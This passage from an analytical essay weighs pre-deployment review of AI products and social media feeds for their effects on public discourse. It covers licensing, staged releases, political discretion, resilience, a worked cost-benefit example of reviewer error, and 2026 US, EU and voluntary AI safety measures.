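Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing the engineers instead. Like doctors, engineers would need training and a licence to build commercial AI, and they could lose the licence for malpractice. Sharma's main example is the rush of AI tools for COVID-19, some of which were built, tested and in use within four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how the tools had been trained or tested. Licensing might well prevent such mistakes. It would help less with a feed that predicts clicks perfectly, because its engineers would have made no technical error. A professional body could still back an engineer who refused to build such a feed, but only if the profession had agreed on a standard for public discourse.

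### Effects that depend on use

Even a good test can fail to predict what happens when people use a system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A test for damage to political debate is likely to miss more than Epic's validation did, because sepsis is at least a condition that doctors can diagnose.

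Wendy Chun, who directs the Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University, says in *Getting ahead of the ethical and societal implications of new tech* (Science Business, 2025) that the social implications of a technology cannot be settled in advance because "they depend on how the technology is used." She therefore wants an ongoing conversation, supported by an international expert body like the panel that advises governments on climate change. She does not oppose early review, and agrees that people give these implications too little thought before release.

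Speakers at the National Academies workshops gave examples of such changes. In one study, team members collaborated less well after they began working with the voice assistant Alexa. A call centre automated its easy calls to save time, which left its staff with only the difficult ones and made them more anxious. A test of the software alone would have shown neither effect. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Charting a safer path for AI*, participants wanted continuous, independent evaluation both before and after deployment.

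Continuing review eases the knowledge problem in Collingridge's dilemma but still faces the control problem, because reviewers learn more about a product each year while it becomes harder to change. Critics of one form of continuing review, the annual reports under the Digital Services Act, found little improvement from one report to the next. If nobody has the power to order changes, reviewers may do no more than document the damage in detail.

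### Political pressure, ritual and delay

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that categories as subjective as "civic discourse" are easy to politicize. A regulator could stretch them to cover whatever issue politicians care about, and platforms might remove lawful posts to be safe. A veto before release would increase that power, because a government could hold back a product without having to show that it had harmed anyone.

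EFF's main example is Romania, where an ultranationalist candidate, Călin Georgescu, unexpectedly won the first round of the 2024 presidential election. After reports of manipulation on TikTok, the constitutional court annulled the result, and the European Commission opened a case against TikTok. The company's risk report had devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, but it defined the risk mainly as misinformation. It left out coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommendations, which became a focus of the Commission's case.

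Romania is better evidence that vague terms let companies define a risk too narrowly than that they let governments censor. EFF cites no case in which the Commission used the term to make a platform remove lawful political speech. It wants companies and regulators to agree on benchmarks, with help from civil society, and does not call for abolishing the reports.

A security dispute in the United States provides stronger evidence of political discretion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the White House set up supposedly voluntary tests for the most advanced models. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce this and had to shut the models down for weeks. According to the Cato Institute,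 the government relied on verbal evidence and published no standard for what would make a model safe.

Cato opposes FDA-style approval but considers this informal system worse than a formal one, which would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. It wants Congress to pass a law. The episode therefore counts against giving officials discretion without rules, whether the review is compulsory or nominally voluntary. Good procedure would not fully remove EFF's worry, because a court can check whether officials followed a test for dangerous capabilities more easily than whether they were fair about "healthy debate". A narrower standard would help, such as asking whether a ranking increases hostility towards supporters of any party and applying the same threshold to every party.

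#### When review becomes a ritual

Parson writes that formal technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely led to rational decisions in advance, and have often drifted towards easier questions or turned into paperwork. The platforms' long but uninformative risk reports suggest that the same can happen to assessments of value risks. Rushing the assessments makes this more likely. Svend Brinkmann, a psychologist on the Danish Council on Ethics, told Science Business that politicians press the council for quick answers even though ethical reflection is slow.

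Assessment can be more than paperwork, since some of the research teams that Stanford's panel reviewed changed their plans. Parson also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, because precaution became part of their equipment and routines. In those industries, a small number of skilled organizations run the systems, and nearly everyone agrees that a crash or a meltdown is a disaster. A small number of skilled organizations run feeds too, but reviewers would lack that agreement about what counts as a disaster. They could partly compensate by stating a measurable prediction in each assessment and checking it a year later.

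#### What delay costs

Requiring assessment before deployment may delay products that would do good. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The harm from delay is easier to see in transport than on social media, where a month without a new video feature hurts few people. But compulsory review would also delay changes meant to reduce harm. A platform that wanted to rank hostile posts lower would have to wait, and Facebook could not have introduced its emergency measures around the 2020 election in time if each had needed approval. Any approval requirement would need an exception that let urgent safeguards be reviewed afterwards, and somebody would have to stop companies from calling every change urgent.

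### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and colleagues take a position between people who expect superintelligence to displace institutions and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They expect AI to improve quickly and capable models to stay widely available, which limits what controls on developers can achieve. They therefore want a broad set of defences and call resilience, society's capacity to cope with harm, "the most neglected component today." They also want to reform institutions, because defending the status quo for its own sake can block improvements.

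The argument for resilience suits the parts of public discourse that no review could cover. If a foreign government runs an openly available model on its own computers, no panel will see its plans, but voters who know where to find official election rules will be harder to mislead. Resilience also helps when assessors have forecast the wrong harm, because a well-staffed fact-checking service is useful against falsehoods from chatbots, feeds or politicians.

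A country cannot always build resilience in time, though. In Myanmar, it would have taken years to train journalists but months to hire reviewers who could read Burmese. Some products also weaken the institutions that resilience depends on. If a feed algorithm takes readers and income away from newsrooms, the public has to pay to repair the damage, even though the company keeps the profit.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Their essay announces a research organization and contains no trials showing which measures make a society more resilient to misinformation or division. It is a good argument for spending more on such measures and testing them, but a weaker one for dropping pre-deployment assessment, since schools, courts and newsrooms could learn from that assessment what to prepare for.

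### What an imperfect review would cost

The dispute is partly about how often reviewers would be wrong. In a hypothetical case, a platform plans 100 product changes, 5 of which are harmful. Reviewers catch 60% of the harmful changes and wrongly stop 20% of the others. So they block 3 harmful changes and 19 harmless ones, and let 2 harmful ones through.

The review, which blocked 3 harmful changes and 19 harmless ones, is worthwhile if the damage it prevented outweighs the benefits lost. For that to be true, an average harmful change must do more than about 6.3 times as much damage as blocking an average harmless one (19 ÷ 3), and the ratio must be higher still once the reviewers' pay is counted. Opponents could call the review a failure because 19 of the 22 blocked changes were harmless, and supporters could reply that it prevented most of the harm, but neither figure is enough to decide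 whether it is worthwhile.

That ratio depends on how easily people can undo each mistake. Suppose a harmless change brings benefits worth 1 unit a month, and a harmful one does 5 units of damage a month until the company notices and withdraws it after six months. If the damage then ends, each harmful change does 30 units of damage, and blocking three prevents 90. If the damage continues at the same rate for two years after withdrawal, each does 150, and blocking three prevents 450.

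The reviewers' mistakes may also be reversible. Users lose 57 units if a quick appeal releases the 19 harmless changes after three months, but 456 if the company abandons the changes and users miss two years of benefits. The table shows the review's net gain or loss.

| | Appeal succeeds after three months | Company abandons the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage ends on withdrawal | +33 | −366 |
| Damage lasts two more years | +393 | −6 |

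The same reviewers, with the same error rates, can therefore do a lot of good or a lot of harm. A fast appeal improves the result by 399 units in either row, while whether the damage lasts changes it by 360. People who support compulsory review because some damage is permanent should care just as much about how quickly appeals correct reviewers' mistakes.

If the review also delays the other 76 harmless changes by a month each, it loses another 76 units, and the gain of 33 becomes a loss of 43. The platform could avoid much of this loss by sending only its riskiest changes to the reviewers. In a group of 100 changes where 20 are harmful, the same reviewers would catch 12 and wrongly stop 16. Even if the damage ended once a harmful change was withdrawn, the review would save 360 units and lose 48, a gain of 312 before counting the month's delay.

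The example assumes that someone notices the damage within six months, which is optimistic for a slow loss of trust or of checking skills. If noticing took two years, each harmful change would do 120 units of damage instead of 30, which strengthens the case for early review. But damage that is hard to notice in use is probably hard to foresee too. If reviewers caught only one of the five harmful changes, they would prevent 120 units of damage rather than 360.

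Nobody has measured these rates for real reviews of value risks. Stanford's panel, for instance, eventually supported every project in its first year, so there are no blocked projects from which to estimate false alarms. A regulator could estimate the rates by asking reviewers to rate changes that a platform had already tested privately, then comparing their ratings with the test results.

### Four designs for a review

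A veto is easiest to justify when the harm is specific, hard to reverse and likely enough to make false alarms worth accepting. An automated canvasser released a week before polling day might qualify, because it is very disruptive for a court to annul an election. Most routine changes to a feed would not. The authority would need a published standard, a deadline and a fast appeals process, and it should have to give its reasons.

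In a staged release, the company gives a change to a small share of users, measures the effects and expands only if the results are acceptable. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes small and easy to correct. In the example above, giving each change to a tenth of users for a month would delay it for everyone else, a loss of about 86 units across the 95 harmless changes. The full review loses 133 units if it delays most harmless changes by a month and the wrongly stopped ones by three. The trial therefore loses less if it catches as many harmful changes as the review and causes few false alarms, and its decisions would at least be based on how people behaved.

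A month-long trial with scattered users would still miss slow effects and changes in how people post, so the company could start with whole cities and keep monitoring after the full release. People in the trial also bear the risk first, so the company should tell them about it and avoid always choosing the same countries. An outsider also needs access to the results, because a company that judges its own trial can expand whatever makes money.

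The law could instead require a company to publish its assessment without needing anyone's approval. This would give the government no power to hold back speech, and the company would have to say publicly what it would count as damage, so readers with a different standard could dispute it. The European reports show that this achieves little when companies leave out their measurements and publish too late to influence a launch. A better rule would require the company to publish before release what it tested, what it found and what it expects to happen.

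Funders and buyers can set conditions without a new licensing law. Parson attributes much of the control over risky research to public funding, which allowed the US government to pause experiments that made dangerous viruses more transmissible. Stanford also attached conditions to funding, on a small scale. Public bodies can do the same when they buy AI. New York City introduced a chatbot to explain the law to businesses, and according to Nguyen it gave wrong answers that put workers' and tenants' rights at risk. A contract that withheld payment until lawyers had checked a sample of answers would probably have exposed the errors. But no government buys Facebook's ranking system, so purchasing conditions don't apply to the feeds that most people use.

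For large feeds, the evidence favours compulsory testing and publication over compulsory approval. Companies can run staged trials but have shown little willingness to publish the results. Regulators don't yet have a standard for public discourse that would justify a general veto. Lazar's conditions for anticipating harm, such as rapid deployment and a wide range of possible outcomes, are a reason to require this testing early, but they don't establish which products a regulator should forbid.

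### What the measures of 2026 cover

New state laws in the United States focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act builds on that law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

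A feed that slowly makes politics more bitter would not meet California's definition, because it would not cause a single incident of that size. These laws also apply only to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the software that ranks posts may not be one. A chatbot that persuaded millions of voters with false claims would come from a company the laws cover, but they do not cover that kind of harm. Unusually, the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to assess an important feature's effects on civic discourse before launching it.

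The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could reach further because its signatories include Meta, Google, SpaceX and OpenAI, which together run many of the largest feeds and chatbots. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, it is uncertain what the auditors will check, but the focus on safety teams and internal controls gives little reason to expect the auditors to assess public discourse.

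Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Those terms suit a cyberattack better than a gradual loss of trust. Meta and Google did not sign, so the promises would not cover Facebook, Instagram or YouTube even if the signatories counted damage to an election as a serious incident.
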